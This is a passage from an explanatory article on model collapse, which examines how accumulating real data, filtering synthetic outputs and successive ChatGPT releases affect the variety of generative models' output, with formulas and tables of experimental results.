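| Synthetic only, but growing every round | About 5.2 | About $\ln n$ |
| Real data and every synthetic batch | 1.63 | Never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$ |

Accumulation protects the bell curve for the same reason. Round $k$ costs $1/(nk^2)$ of the variance on average instead of $1/n$, so the share left in the long run is

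$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\Big)=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

With 100 samples per round, that is 98.4%. An answer that is rare in the real data can become rarer but can't vanish from the pool.

A model can lose details that matter even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on a growing set of real and generated faces, the error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Their language experiments measured test loss, not the variety of the stories. The "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiments don't show how well the variety of human writing survives.

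Researchers still describe the danger differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, while *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) stresses the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and the growth of the dataset. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues describe an image experiment in which error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

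Training on synthetic text can also improve a model. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters got better at reasoning, mathematics and code after training on text it had generated without a prompt. Generic pretraining text did not produce the same gains, and the benefit varied between models. Tests of these skills have right answers, so a model could score better on them while its other writing became narrower.

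### Selecting which outputs to keep

Developers usually filter a model's outputs before training on them, which can remove errors but also unusual good examples. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied filters that compare synthetic data with a small, unrepresentative set of real data. A hospital that can't see other hospitals' records might have only such a set.

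In their theory, each round keeps a fixed share of the samples, those closest to a target, and adds them to the pool. They proved that the variance falls to zero even though the original data stay in the pool, and that it eventually shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\psi}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. A stricter filter can make $\psi$ larger, which speeds up the collapse.

A bell curve shows how fast this can be. Suppose the filter keeps the quarter of the samples nearest the centre. These have only 3.3% of the curve's variance. If the pool starts with one batch of real data and gains one equally large filtered batch per round, and the batches are big enough to ignore sampling error, then

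$$V_t\approx V_{t-1}\Big(1-\frac{0.967}{t+1}\Big)$$

After one round, 52% of the variance is left, after ten rounds 10%, and after a hundred 1.2%. The collapse depends on the filter always rejecting three quarters of the samples, which makes it stricter as the curve narrows. A filter that accepted anything within a fixed distance of the centre would reject fewer and fewer samples, and the narrowing would slow almost to a stop.

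Qiao and colleagues tested selection on image generators. In each round, a filter chose a quarter of the generator's images for a pool, and the next generator trained on a random part of that pool. The pool contained no real images. Ten parties held the real images as reference sets, each with a skewed mix of image types.

The table gives the results after ten rounds. The first number in each cell is a distance from real images, where lower is better. The second is recall, the share of the real images' range that the generated ones cover:

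| Selection | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 / 0.48 | 95 / 0.53 | 96 / 0.28 |
| Nearest to cluster centres | 102 / 0.40 | 89 / 0.53 | 87 / 0.48 |
| Nearest to the reference average | 116 / 0.35 | 111 / 0.58 | 87 / 0.46 |
| Matching the reference spread | 115 / 0.47 | 131 / 0.55 | 92 / 0.51 |
| Combined references from all parties | 71 / 0.58 | 65 / 0.71 | 69 / 0.71 |

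On CIFAR-10, every ordinary filter covered less of the real range than random selection did. On STL-10, they covered as much or more, although two of them moved further from the real images overall. On faces, all the filters helped. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the theory does. They show that a skewed reference set sometimes makes filtering worse than no filtering. When the reference sets were representative, filtering reduced the damage.

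The best method combined information from all the parties' references without sharing the images. This suggests that what a filter selects for matters more than whether one is used. *Learning by Surprise* supports this for text: its most effective remedy was a filter that favoured passages the model predicted poorly. Qiao and colleagues' theory also applies when developers keep only the answers a reward model scores highest. But their main experiments used images, so it is still uncertain how quickly this would narrow a language model's output.

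### Successive ChatGPT models

All these experiments create the feedback deliberately. Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues instead looked for its effects in released products. Their March 2026 paper, *Experimental evidence of progressive ChatGPT models self-convergence*, reports that recent ChatGPT models produce less varied text than earlier ones, as measured by text similarity. They call this "self-convergence" and suggest that synthetic web text in the training data may be the cause.

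A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, although the paper describes this setting as explicitly prompting for variety. The result therefore concerns the models' default behaviour, not their ability to vary their answers on request.

The larger problem is that OpenAI could change the pretraining text and the tuning between releases. Suppose an old model gives an effective number of ten different answers to a prompt and a new one gives six. Two opposite explanations fit:

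| Pretraining text | Tuning | Answers if synthetic text is the cause | Answers if tuning is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10 | 10 |
| New | Old | 6 | 10 |
| Old | New | 10 | 6 |
| New | New | 6 | 6 |

Comparing releases shows only the first and last rows, where the explanations agree. Adding more releases doesn't help if both factors keep changing together. Patel and colleagues found a similar trend across companies. They acknowledge that release dates reflect combined changes in data, architecture and post-training, and they don't treat the trend as causal.

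Tuning is strong enough to produce such a decline. Karouzos and colleagues measured a 62% fall in embedding distance when a single base model was fine-tuned. In the three model lines where Parikh could test intermediate stages, supervised fine-tuning also caused the largest narrowing, towards words the base model already favoured.

The two explanations also overlap, because developers often use synthetic text for tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that a student model can inherit and amplify its teacher's lack of variety. But Parikh's results show that this effect depends on the rest of the training. DeepSeek's V3.2 has synthetic reasoning examples in its training lineage, yet its one-word answers were among the most unusual given by the 105 models.

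The decline may not affect every kind of variety either. Wright and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models made more varied factual claims than older ones. A text-similarity measure might not detect this if newer models present more facts in a more uniform style.

Separating the causes would require the two middle rows of the table. A developer could pretrain one model on human text and another on the same amount of mixed text, then tune both the same way. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) includes a related control, comparing models trained repeatedly on human-written data with models trained on regenerated data. For ChatGPT, the most useful evidence would be the base models behind successive releases. If synthetic web text caused the decline, later base models should be less varied than earlier ones, even before tuning.
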